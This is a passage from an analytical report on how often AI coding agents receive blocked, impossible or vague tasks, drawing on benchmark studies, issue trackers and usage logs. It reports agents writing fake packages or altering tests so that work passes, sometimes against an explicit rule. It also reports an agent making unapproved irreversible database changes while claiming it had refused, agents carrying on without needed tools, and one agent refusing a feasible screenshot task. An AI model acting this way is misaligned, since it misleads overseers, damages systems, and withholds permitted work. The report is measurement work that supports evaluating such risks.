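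Matter's rate counts every stand-in, including any that the agent declares in its final explanation. The baseline instructions did not forbid stand-ins, and some users might find a declared one helpful. An analyst who counts only undeclared stand-ins as harm would have to read those explanations and might get a lower rate. Agents sometimes produce stand-ins even when the prompt explicitly forbids them. In SetupX, 15 of 24 runs produced a fake package despite such a rule. One agent cited the rule and wrote the package anyway, calling it "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

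### Carrying on without a needed tool

Cheng and colleagues measured an earlier step, whether an agent recognises that it should stop. Their method, FeasiGen, blocks a task by removing its critical tools, as described in the first section. They applied it to four existing datasets and identified the critical tools from successful runs by GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They kept only tasks that all three models had solved with the same critical tools, which left 1,036 blocked tasks from the original 2,327.

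Nine models were then told to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to give a stop signal if a required tool was missing. The false continue rate, the share of blocked tasks on which the model carried on, ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. In a comparison of two designs, dividing the work between a planner and an executor lowered the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. Users rarely ask an agent to check feasibility first, so the rates might be higher without that instruction.

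Each model's figure is the average of its rates on the four datasets, weighted equally. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on in 29.4% of tasks in one dataset of function calls and 99.1% of tasks in a dataset of retail and airline conversations. Its published average is 55.4%, but it would be about 44% if every task counted equally, because only 107 of the 1,036 tasks come from the retail and airline dataset.

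Carrying on wastes time and money but is not a harm in itself, since the agent may try a few things and then report that it could not finish. The class harm rate is the false continue rate multiplied by the share of continued runs that end in harm. If that share were one in ten, the harm rate would be about 2% for GPT-5.5 and 7% for Qwen3.5-9B. Cheng and colleagues did not measure the share, so their false continue rates give just an upper limit on the harm rate, and even that holds only if an agent that gives the stop signal really does stop.

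### Running into security restrictions

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of obstacles that companies create on purpose. They ran 12 models, each in its own harness, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The strictest of their three settings allowed connections only to 205 listed internet domains, made most of the file system read-only, and removed administrator rights. The agents received no warning of these restrictions and discovered each one only when an operation failed.

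Davidovich and colleagues then worked out which tasks were still solvable. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 tasks. It failed for another 32, but the researchers could write a different solution that complied with the restrictions. The remaining seven were impossible under the strict setting because they required something it forbade.

Complete records of refused operations exist for 2,051 trials, and 675 of these (33%) included at least one refused operation. The share was 14.4% on tasks where the standard solution still worked, 51.6% where only a different solution worked, and 67.8% on impossible tasks. These percentages measure how often agents met an obstacle, and the study did not grade whether what they did next was proper.

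A refusal is also a poor sign that a task is impossible. About a third of trials on the impossible tasks recorded no refusal. If the 2,051 trials are spread evenly over the tasks, only about one in six trials with a refusal came from an impossible task. Counting individual refusals instead of trials creates a further problem, because agents kept retrying. Trials that ran into the network restriction recorded an average of 10.5 network refusals, while trials that ran into the limits on administrator rights recorded an average of 1.4 refusals of that kind.

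The agents seldom gave up. On the 82 solvable tasks, 2.4% of runs without restrictions and 2.7% of runs under the strict setting failed after stopping unusually early, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. Persistence was reasonable on these tasks because a permitted solution existed. In 200 runs that Davidovich and colleagues read, the extra work came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code after a download had failed. The same habit could lead to misconduct on the seven impossible tasks, where no permitted workaround exists, but someone would have to grade those runs for rule-breaking to measure this.

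### What a small number of runs can rule out

GPT-5.6 Luna's result of zero in 16 under Matter's strongest countermeasures does not mean that its harm rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, uses this limit. It is 31% after eight runs with no harm, 17% after 16, and 9% after 32. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 runs with no harm. If 5% of a company's tasks are blocked, finding no harm in 16 runs means that blocked tasks could add between 0 and 0.85 percentage points to the expected harm rate. The upper figure is larger than the ordinary harm rate of either fictitious model in the previous section.

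High rates are much less of a problem. By the same reasoning, 16 harms in 16 runs imply a true rate of at least 83%. The measured 100% is then too high by a factor of at most 1.2, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how many tasks are blocked.

Both limits assume that the 16 runs are independent draws from the whole class of blocked tasks, but Matter used only two blocked projects. If runs on the same project always ended the same way, the 16 runs would contain no more information than two runs, and the upper limit for zero harms would be 78%. The true limit for the class lies between 17% and 78%.

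Khurdi's experiments show that a test with few runs can easily mislead. They cover nine models and 20 tasks in customer service and IT support, with 8, 16 or 32 runs per task. In one task, an agent should stop because it lacks the committee approval needed to change a company system. Khurdi compared the database before and after each run to check for irreversible changes outside the task's scope. Claude Opus 4.6 made such a change in 5 of 32 runs, or 16%. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and eight runs would miss it about a quarter of the time. Qwen3-32B caused damage in 3 of 8 runs in a pilot and in 1 of 16 in a longer test. Both results are compatible with a true rate of around 15%.

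No model damaged the database in every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 in 16. This does not hold for all blocked tasks, since two models cheated every time in Matter's projects. Khurdi notes that none of the five harmful combinations of model and task in the main test caused damage in every run, but that the true share of harmful combinations that do so could still be as high as 45%.

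Comparing databases also caught harm that other methods would have missed. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama-3.3-70B made the unapproved change while its output said it had refused, so a false continue rate based on its statements would have counted those 12 runs as safe stops. The benchmark's checker covered only the parts of the database that the task named, and on the approval task it passed 18 of the 20 harmful runs by the three models in the main test.

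### Which rates can be combined

ImpossibleBench's rate on impossible tasks can't be paired with Gray Swan's rate on ordinary tasks, because the models are different and passing a faulty test is a different harm from deleting another team's file.

ImpossibleBench and Matter's study cannot supply the missing rate of cheating on ordinary tasks, because both detect cheating by finding tests that pass when they should fail. On an ordinary task, a pass is the desired result, so passing does not distinguish cheating from honest work. Matter's control project shows that the agent could finish a feasible task, but not that it did so without cheating.

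Khurdi's method works on any task because it looks for damage directly. Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs (16%) on the approval task and in none of its 192 runs on the other 19 tasks, which puts its rate on those at no more than about 1.5%. If the approval task represented all blocked tasks, and blocked tasks made up 5% of real use, the expected harm rate would be between 0.05 × 0.156 = 0.8% and 0.8% + 0.95 × 1.5% = 2.2%. This range treats the 16% as exact. Most of it comes from the unblocked tasks, although the agent never caused damage on them. The calculation has the right form, but its inputs are weak because only one task represents blocked tasks and Khurdi designed the whole suite to provoke damage.

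| Study | Task class | Outcome counted | Unit | Rate | Use in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, one-off SWE-bench | Broken, and impossible as specified | Passing a test that contradicts the specification | Run of up to ten submissions | 39–76% (five 2025 models) | Harm rate for impossible tasks; needs an ordinary rate for the same model and harm |
| Matter, simple agent | Blocked | Tests pass because of a fake package or altered test | Run | 16/16 without countermeasures; 0/16 with the strongest | Harm rate for blocked tasks; needs an ordinary rate for the same model and harm |
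| Khurdi, approval task | Blocked | Irreversible change outside the task's scope | Run | 1/16 to 12/16 | Can be combined with the same model's rate on the other 19 tasks |
| Cheng and colleagues | Blocked | Carrying on instead of stopping | Task | 23.5–73.9% (nine models) | Not a harm rate; upper limit only |
| Davidovich and colleagues, strict setting | Solvable and impossible tasks | At least one refused operation | Trial | 14.4%, 51.6% and 67.8%, by solvability | Not a harm rate |
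| Gray Swan | Described as ordinary | Cheating | Run, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8–62.8% (20 models) | Not with any rate above |

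## Estimates of frequency from issue trackers

An issue tracker lists the bugs and requests people have reported for a piece of software. Each entry, called an issue, has a title, a description and usually a discussion. Developers mark it as open or closed and may add a label such as "bug" or "wontfix". On GitHub, the website that hosts the projects in this section, they can also link an issue to a pull request, which is a proposed code change that maintainers merge or reject.

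Issue trackers are a natural source for estimating a deployment share because people write issues to get work done, and a developer can pass an issue to a coding agent unchanged. An analyst would draw a random sample of issues, label each as clear, underspecified, broken or infeasible, and count the labels. The result is a deployment share only if agents receive the same mix of issues and the labels describe the request itself. Most published counts fail one of these conditions, but the direction of the resulting bias can often be identified.

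### The annotation behind SWE-bench Verified

The best-known count comes from SWE-bench, one of the two sets of coding tasks that ImpossibleBench altered. Each task gives the agent an issue from one of 12 Python projects and checks its work with hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers examined 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. They rated defects in the description and the tests from 0 to 3, and OpenAI counted a 2 or 3 as serious. By this standard, 38.3% of tasks had an underspecified description and 61.1% had tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other defects and built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the rest.

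These shares are high partly because of how OpenAI combined the ratings. Three developers rated each task and the most severe rating counted, so a single objection was enough to flag the description or the tests. The average annotator objected to between 12.8% of descriptions, if only one of the three objected to each flagged description, and 38.3%, if all three always agreed. For the tests, the range is 20.4% to 61.1%. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably overzealous. Strict filtering is sensible when the aim is a clean benchmark, but it raises an estimate of frequency.

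The two defects also overlap heavily. Since OpenAI discarded only 68.3% of tasks in total, at least 31.1% must have had both a vague description and unfair tests, and at most 7.2% had a vague description with fair tests. A single detail missing from the description can cause both defects. For example, one issue in the scikit-learn project was about a function that ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the function to show a warning with a particular wording, which the developers had settled on in a later discussion that the agent could not see.

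### The 2026 audits

By early 2026 the best models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, and progress had slowed. To check whether defective tasks explained the remaining failures, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these tasks had serious defects. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other problems.

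The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected because a model often failed them. It corresponds to 82 tasks, so at least 16.4% of the full 500 were seriously defective, even though three annotators had approved each one.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, which meant the models had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the software's release notes that was required by the hidden tests but not by the issue. A pass therefore doesn't prove that the instructions made a task possible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

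Later that year it withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Some of the broken tasks are too easy rather than impossible, because their tests accept incomplete work. Excluding tasks where this was the main complaint, the shares fall to 23.3% for the agents and 24.7% for the engineers.

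An earlier forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, warned against the benchmark after an audit of 100 tasks. In one task, the tests required an "is not one of" operator to return false for a value that was not in the list. The project once had this bug and later fixed it, but the benchmark had copied the old tests. A commenter who had audited the whole set reported that 15–24% of its tasks were unsolvable, which roughly agrees with the adjusted figures.

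In its February audit, OpenAI called a test too wide if it checked for functions that the description omitted, but in the later audit it called this defect an underspecified prompt. An analyst who copied these categories would class the same task as broken under the first audit and underspecified under the second, and would apply a different harm rate each time.

### Unfair tests are a defect of scoring

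Counting tasks with unfair tests as broken overestimates the share of broken tasks in real use, probably by a lot. SWE-bench's agents never see the hidden tests, so they have no reason to get around them, whereas ImpossibleBench's agents learned when they had failed a test and could try again. A user's request usually comes without hidden tests, and the user reads the result or runs tests that the agent can run too. Multiplying the 61.1% by the 76% of ImpossibleBench tasks on which GPT-5 cheated would therefore overstate how often it cheats, giving a rate of 46% for all coding tasks.

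The true share is still above zero. The faulty tests in the "is not one of" example came from a real project, and an agent working there at the time could have seen that the tests contradicted the requirements. None of the audits counted how often agents meet such contradictions.

A dispute over ProgramBench shows how hidden tests can make a task impossible by accident. In this benchmark, an agent receives documentation and a program that it can run but not read, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. A task counts as resolved only if the new program passes every hidden test. The post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objects that some tests cover behaviour that an agent could not reasonably discover. Its example is seqtk, a program for analysing biological sequences, which has two commands that appear in the tests but not in the documentation. The agent could find them only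 by guessing their names.

ProgramBench had already acknowledged that undocumented behaviour might be borderline impossible to discover, so the disagreement is mainly about how often this matters. The post gives one confirmed case but doesn't estimate how common such cases are. It also acknowledges that a guess could in principle succeed, so the task may be extremely hard rather than strictly impossible. A commenter noticed a separate problem in one task, where the original program failed 79 tests, about 10% of the total, and the benchmark ignored them.

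Requiring a pass on every test makes such flaws much more damaging. If one test in 100 covers undiscoverable behaviour, and these tests are spread at random, 63% of tasks with 100 tests contain at least one and cannot be resolved. If 95 passes out of 100 were enough, almost none of these tasks would be impossible for this reason. Someone who wanted a replacement for seqtk would judge it by the commands they use and might never notice that an undocumented command was missing.

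### Vague issues and the chance to ask

The 38.3% figure for vague descriptions suits agents that work unattended from the issue text alone, but it overstates how many tasks stay underspecified when a user is available to answer questions. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* required annotators to imagine an engineer who could see all the code but could not ask for clarification, and did not allow them to read the discussion below the issue. The people who reported these issues, however, were writing to maintainers who could reply.

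*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests how much agents benefit from having their questions answered. GPT-4o shortened each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, keeping the technical terms but removing much of the detail. Agents then worked with the full issue, with the shortened issue, or with the shortened issue and a requirement to ask questions. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered from the full issue.

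Asking questions raised the share of solved issues by up to 74% over working from the shortened issue alone. By asking, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of the success rate they had with the full issue, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. But most of the models rarely asked unless pushed. When the prompt said only that they could ask if something was unclear, Sonnet 4 asked no questions on about 44% of the shortened issues, and Haiku 3.5 asked none on about 97%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when the prompt called questions critical to success. Newer models may do better, but having a user available reduces the number of unrepaired tasks only if the agent asks.

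*Ambig-SWE* doesn't measure how often issues are vague, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues made every issue vague on purpose. They found that naturally vague issues contain more code, error messages and links than the ones they shortened, so agents working on real issues have more information. But their simulated user may have been more cooperative than a real one.

### Issues that developers close without a fix

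SWE-bench includes only issues that developers later resolved, so almost none of its requests are impossible. Estimating how often requests are impossible requires a sample that also includes the issues developers turned down.

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IssueLighter*, provide a recent one. They read 520 issues that users had opened from August 2025 onwards in three Python projects (pandas, scikit-learn and mypy) and that developers had closed by March 2026. The maintainers had not accepted the central claim of 257 of these, or 49.4%. Most of the 257 are a poor match for the idea of an impossible task:

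| Why the maintainers turned the issue down | Issues | Share of all 520 | Closest task class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's underlying technology rules out a fix | 8 | 1.5% | Impossible |
| The problem lies in another project | 24 | 4.6% | Blocked, if the agent cannot change that project |
| Nobody could reproduce the problem | 26 | 5.0% | Usually underspecified |
| The report contains too little information | 15 | 2.9% | Underspecified |
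| The user misunderstood how the software should behave | 97 | 18.7% | Broken, because the request rests on an error |
| The change is possible but unwanted or unnecessary | 58 | 11.2% | Ordinary |
| Other reasons, such as a bug that a newer version has fixed | 29 | 5.6% | Varies |

The share of impossible issues is therefore 1.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.8% to 3.0%. Adding the issues that belong to another project, could not be reproduced or lacked information raises the share to 14%, so the choice of definition affects the estimate far more than sampling error does. Even the 95% interval is too wide to support a choice between the fictitious models A and B, because it includes their break-even share of just under 1%.

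The 97 misunderstandings are the hardest to classify. If a user reports correct behaviour as a bug, an agent can often make the requested change and damage the software. This risk differs from cheating on an impossible task, and no laboratory rate in the previous section measures it.

An older study, *Won't We Fix this Issue?* (Panichella, Canfora and Di Sorbo, 2019), gives a similar figure for impossible issues. It collected 6,330 closed issues from 279 C# projects, of which 1,844 (29.1%) were labeled "wontfix". In a sample of 667 of these, developers had declined 4.9% because a fix was impossible or too expensive. Multiplying the two shares gives 1.4% of all closed issues. This probably overstates the share that were impossible, because it includes fixes that were merely expensive and because the researchers chose C# expecting many "wontfix" issues. But it misses impossible issues that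 developers closed under another label.

More recently, Curtis, Kasiviswanathan and Eisty (2025), in *Deciphering WONTFIX*, read 400 "wontfix" issues drawn from 44,376 in very popular projects. They put 11% in a category for requests that were technically infeasible, too difficult or not worth the added complexity. Another 15% concerned one user's own machine or settings, 10% belonged to another project, and 25% had received no real discussion. These shares of rejected issues can't be converted into shares of all issues, because Curtis and colleagues did not collect the accepted ones. Only about 30% of the projects used the label.

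Projects also use the labels very differently. *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (Gön, Dinç and colleagues, 2026) counted 38,789 closed reports in the Brave web browser's tracker. Of these, 925 (2.4%) had a "wontfix" label, which Brave uses when the software is working as intended. Another 712 (1.8%) had a label for problems that nobody could reproduce, compared with 5.0% in the three Python projects. *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (2021) cites an estimate of about 17%. This ninefold range for what sounds like the same category suggests that labelling habits account for much of the difference.

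Gön and colleagues reread 302 Brave reports that the project had labelled invalid and found that 60 of them (20%) described real defects that required a change to the code. For another 23, the discussion contained too little information to decide. Counting "invalid" labels without reading the issues would therefore overstate the share of defective requests.

### Rejected pull requests

Pull requests written by agents are closer to deployment, because somebody gave the agent each task. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them, written by five coding agents, and found that maintainers had merged 71.5%. The remainder is a poor upper limit on defective tasks, because the reasons for rejection were mostly unrelated to the task. In the paper's sample of 600 rejected requests, 228 had received no meaningful human review, 142 duplicated other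 work, 99 had failed automated tests, and only seven reflected a misunderstanding of the task.

Maintainers reject bug fixes more often. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) reports that they rejected 46.4% of 3,225 fixes by four agents. In a sample of 306 rejected fixes, the paper attributes 23 to a failure of the agent or its provider, such as a lost session, 21 to failed automated tests and two to ambiguous requirements. It gives no clear reason for 151. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of 353 rejected pull requests. Workflow reasons such as duplication or inactivity explained 31.2%, and 33.1% had no visible explanation.

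Only one of these studies, *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026), has a category that resembles a blocked task. It covers pull requests that failed because the agent could not access something it needed, such as private data or another repository. Two of the 545 rejected pull requests in the sample fit this category, both written by GitHub Copilot. The sample included 109 rejected pull requests from each agent, although some agents are much more active than others. Weighting Copilot's two cases by its actual number of rejections gives about 0.1% of all closed pull requests by agents. Most of Copilot's rejections came without a reason. If these had the same mix of causes as the explained ones, the share would be about 0.5%. Two cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that reviewers rarely mention missing access.

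Both figures probably underestimate the frequency of blocked tasks. An agent that stops safely may never open a pull request, so its task is not counted. An agent that hides the obstacle, like those in Matter's study that wrote fake packages, may pass the automated tests and have its work merged. The sample therefore tends to miss the tasks where the agent behaved best and some where it behaved worst. A count based on rejections also misses vague tasks where the agent guessed right.

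### From trackers to the tasks agents receive

Maintainers normally sort new issues before anyone works on them. If a developer gives an agent only issues that a maintainer has accepted, the agent would never receive most of the 257 rejected issues in the sample by Ran and colleagues, so the tracker share is too high an estimate for that agent. If a company lets an agent respond to every new issue, the share applies more directly, and it may rise as people use language models to write plausible but mistaken reports.

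The sample also excludes 265 issues that were opened by maintainers or scripts, duplicated other issues or had received no response. Maintainers' issues are likely candidates for delegation to an agent, and maintainers know what the project can do. If none of the 265 was impossible, including them would lower the share of impossible issues from 1.5% to 1.0%.

Many tasks never become issues. A developer may type a request straight into an agent's command line, and office workers who ask an agent to update a spreadsheet have no tracker. Trackers could therefore overstate or understate how often tasks are underspecified, because a typed request is often shorter than an issue but its author is usually there to answer questions. They probably understate how often tasks are blocked, because popular open-source projects keep their code and most of their tools public, while a company's agent may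 need private servers, customer databases and accounts that it has no permission to use. Usage logs such as SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, directly record the requests that users type to agents.

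## Estimates of frequency from usage logs

Usage logs record both what the user typed and what the agent did. The main log studies counted user complaints, questions from the agent, unfinished jobs and other events that are easier to spot than a blocked or impossible task. None of them took a random sample of tasks and checked which ones the agent could have completed by permitted means, so converting their counts into a share of blocked or impossible tasks takes further assumptions.

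### Interruptions and pushback in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected coding sessions from developers who had installed Entire.io's logging tool and published their logs alongside their code. By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

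In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its work in another 45.7%, for a total of about half of all turns. An earlier abstract of *SWE-chat* reported a total of 44%, based on about 6,000 sessions and 63,000 prompts.

Pushback is a much broader category than blocked tasks. It covers corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work, and under its written instructions the judge counts "on second thought, skip the tests" as a correction. Interruptions also occur on ordinary tasks that the agent has misread. One user asked for a change to a README file, and the agent started running installation commands instead, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

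Baumann and colleagues also had a language model rate the success of each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. They read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions and found that the most common problems were users interrupting before the agent had produced anything useful and agents doing work unrelated to the request. Missing access and impossible requests were not among the most common problems, but such a small sample provides little information about rare problems.

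The dataset probably misses many blocked tasks, because it includes a session only if the developer commits some code. A developer who gives up when the agent can't reach a database may leave no record. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 10% of all sessions were abandoned and scored zero, the average score would fall from 73.2 to 65.9. The blocked share could change far more. With the same 10% abandoned, if 1% of recorded sessions and 20% of abandoned ones were blocked, the share for all sessions would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, almost three times the recorded share.

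The sample also contains fewer than 18,000 independent observations, because its 18,000 sessions come from 589 users and about 16% come from Entire.io's own code repository. One developer with a misconfigured server could noticeably change the measured share of a rare class.

Text logged as a user's message is not always a request written by a person. *RealSWE* (2026) took the first request from each session in an earlier snapshot of the dataset and filtered these requests to study how people write. It kept 718 and removed 871, of which 542 were written by a language model and 273 were text inserted by a tool. An estimate of how often people make vague requests must exclude both kinds of text, but an estimate of how often agents receive vague requests should include the requests written by a language model, because agents have to act on those too.

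### Breakdowns in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong in more detail. Its 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories include 5,785 from the early release of SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap. The other 14,789 come from developers who published chat histories exported with the tool SpecStory. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In a second pass, it discarded episodes that the quoted evidence did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896.

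The episodes fall into seven main categories. One episode can belong to several, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | A frequent cause within the category |
|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Failure to follow a clear instruction (74%) |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Underspecified instruction (44%) |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Not clear from the log (48%) |
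| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Not clear from the log (50%) |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Acting before gathering enough information (41%) |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Expanding the scope of the task (67%) |
| Ran malformed commands or tool calls | 2.9% | No figure given |

None of the categories or causes corresponds to blocked or impossible tasks. An episode requires a complaint from the developer, so there is none if an agent asks for a missing password and the developer supplies it, or if the agent invents a substitute and the developer doesn't notice. Some blocked tasks may be among the 26.9% of episodes whose cause could not be determined.

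In a few episodes, an agent made the opposite mistake and treated a feasible task as blocked. One agent declined to take a screenshot although it had a browser tool that could do so. Complaints about refusals therefore can't all be counted as blocked tasks.

The study comes closer to measuring underspecified tasks. Tang and colleagues attribute 15.4% of episodes, or about 2,476, to instructions that were vague, incomplete or inconsistent. If each occurred in a different session, they would affect 12% of sessions. The real figure is probably lower because episodes cluster. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session with none. If those rates are stable, about 41% of sessions contain at least one episode, and those sessions average almost two.

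A rate per message is easier to compare with other studies. Agents built into a code editor had 0.132 episodes per user message, and agents on the command line had 0.051. In editors, 17.7% of episodes were blamed on underspecified instructions, compared with 11.2% on the command line. That works out to about 2.3 such episodes per 100 messages in editors and 0.6 on the command line.

These are the vague requests that went wrong and drew a complaint, so the total number of vague requests must be higher. How much higher depends on how often a vague request ends in a complaint:

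share of vague requests = (complaints about vague requests per message) / (chance that a vague request leads to a complaint)

If half of all vague requests led to complaints, 4.6% of messages in editors would be vague, and if only a tenth did, 23% would be. Nobody has measured what share of vague requests lead to complaints.

The labels are also uncertain. Two reviewers judged 93% of 200 sampled episodes to be genuine, but the model's labels for causes matched the researchers' agreed labels only 72% of the time. The researchers had initially agreed with each other 65% of the time.

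### Why Claude Code stops to ask

The only log study with a figure close to blocked tasks is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic used Claude to examine 500,000 completed turns in interactive Claude Code sessions and group the reasons why the agent had stopped to consult the user:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
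| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The cases in the 12% nearly fit the definition of a blocked task, since the user can fix the problem by supplying what is missing. Some of the 21% may also be blocked tasks, for example if the agent needed a test result because it had no permission to run the test. Counting all of the 21% as blocked would raise the blocked figure from 12% to 33%.

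These are shares of stops, however, and most turns contain no such stop. Converting them to a share of sessions requires three more numbers:

share of sessions = *q* × *s* × *T* / *k*

Here *q* is the share of turns in which the agent stops to ask, *s* is the share of those stops made for the reason in question, *T* is the average number of turns per session, and *k* is the average number of stops for that reason in sessions with at least one. Multiplying *q*, *s* and *T* gives the average number of stops for that reason per session, and dividing by *k* ensures that a session with several is counted only once.

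Estimates of *q* differ widely. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. In Anthropic's data the rate was 16.4% for the most complex goals, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic, and less than half that for the simplest. Part of the gap may come from how Baumann and colleagues counted clarifications. Their example is a call to a special tool for asking questions. If they counted only such calls, they missed questions that the agent wrote as ordinary text, which is a natural way to ask for a password.

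If Claude Code stops in 3% of turns (*q* = 3%) and 12% of those stops are to request missing access, it would request access in 0.36% of turns. SWE-chat has about 13 prompts per session, so this is 0.047 requests per session. At most 4.7% of sessions would then contain a request, or 1.6% if each affected session had three. With *q* = 16.4%, the rates would be 2.0% of turns and up to 26% of sessions. These higher figures assume that missing access also accounts for 12% of stops on the most complex goals. They also take the number of prompts per session (*T*) from a different group of users, and complex goals may need more turns. The same calculation for vague requests gives 0.4% to 2.1% of turns.

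Counting an agent's requests for access misses every blocked task on which the agent carried on, and those tasks can lead to fake packages and false claims of success. In the laboratory test by Cheng and colleagues, models recognised between 26% and 76% of blocked tasks. If Claude Code recognises a similar share, the estimate rises from 0.36% to 2.0% of turns to about 0.5% to 7.5%. The range could be wider still, because the models in that test had instructions to check for missing tools. The count probably also includes some tasks that the agent could have finished without the access it requested, since Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions.

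The reasons Anthropic reports for user interruptions confirm that interruptions are a poor measure of defective tasks. Users interrupted most often to add technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Another 14% of interruptions came when users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were monitoring the agent more actively, and their tasks are unlikely to have been blocked almost twice as often as those of new users.

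All of these figures come from one company's coding product. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that agents make through Anthropic's public API, but Anthropic can't reliably link those calls into sessions. The study has no comparable data on why agents stop in customer service, finance and other office work.

### Unfinished research tasks at OpenAI

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents finish the work that OpenAI's researchers give them. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

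The remaining 54% of the shorter tasks is a very loose upper limit on the share that were impossible. Those tasks also include feasible ones that were too hard for the agent, ones that the researcher abandoned, and ones that the agent completed with some help.

If researchers assigned the same kinds of task in March and October, at least 23% of the tasks were beyond the March agents but within reach of the October ones. Those tasks went unfinished in March because of the agents' limitations, but the March figures didn't distinguish them from impossible tasks. Each improvement in the agents lowers the upper limit on the share of tasks that are impossible, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining tasks a still better agent would finish. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the comparison between March and October is uncertain.

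Success also varied with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. At most 21% of the monitoring tasks and 75% of the coding tasks could therefore have been impossible. This difference more likely reflects how hard the work is than how often researchers ask for something impossible.

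Counting the tasks that agents completed with human help would give a tighter limit on the share that were impossible. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks completed unaided were less than half of all successes, so agents succeeded on more than 70% of tasks and fewer than 30% could have been impossible. This limit does not apply to blocked tasks, because a human may have intervened by supplying a missing file or permission.

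Impossible tasks can also fall outside the remainder. In the September analysis, a language model working as an agent judged each outcome, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the October analysis left out a fifth of all tasks for this reason and all of them were impossible, the limit would rise from 54% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.54 = 63%. The judge would also record an impossible task as a success if the agent faked a result well enough to fool it.

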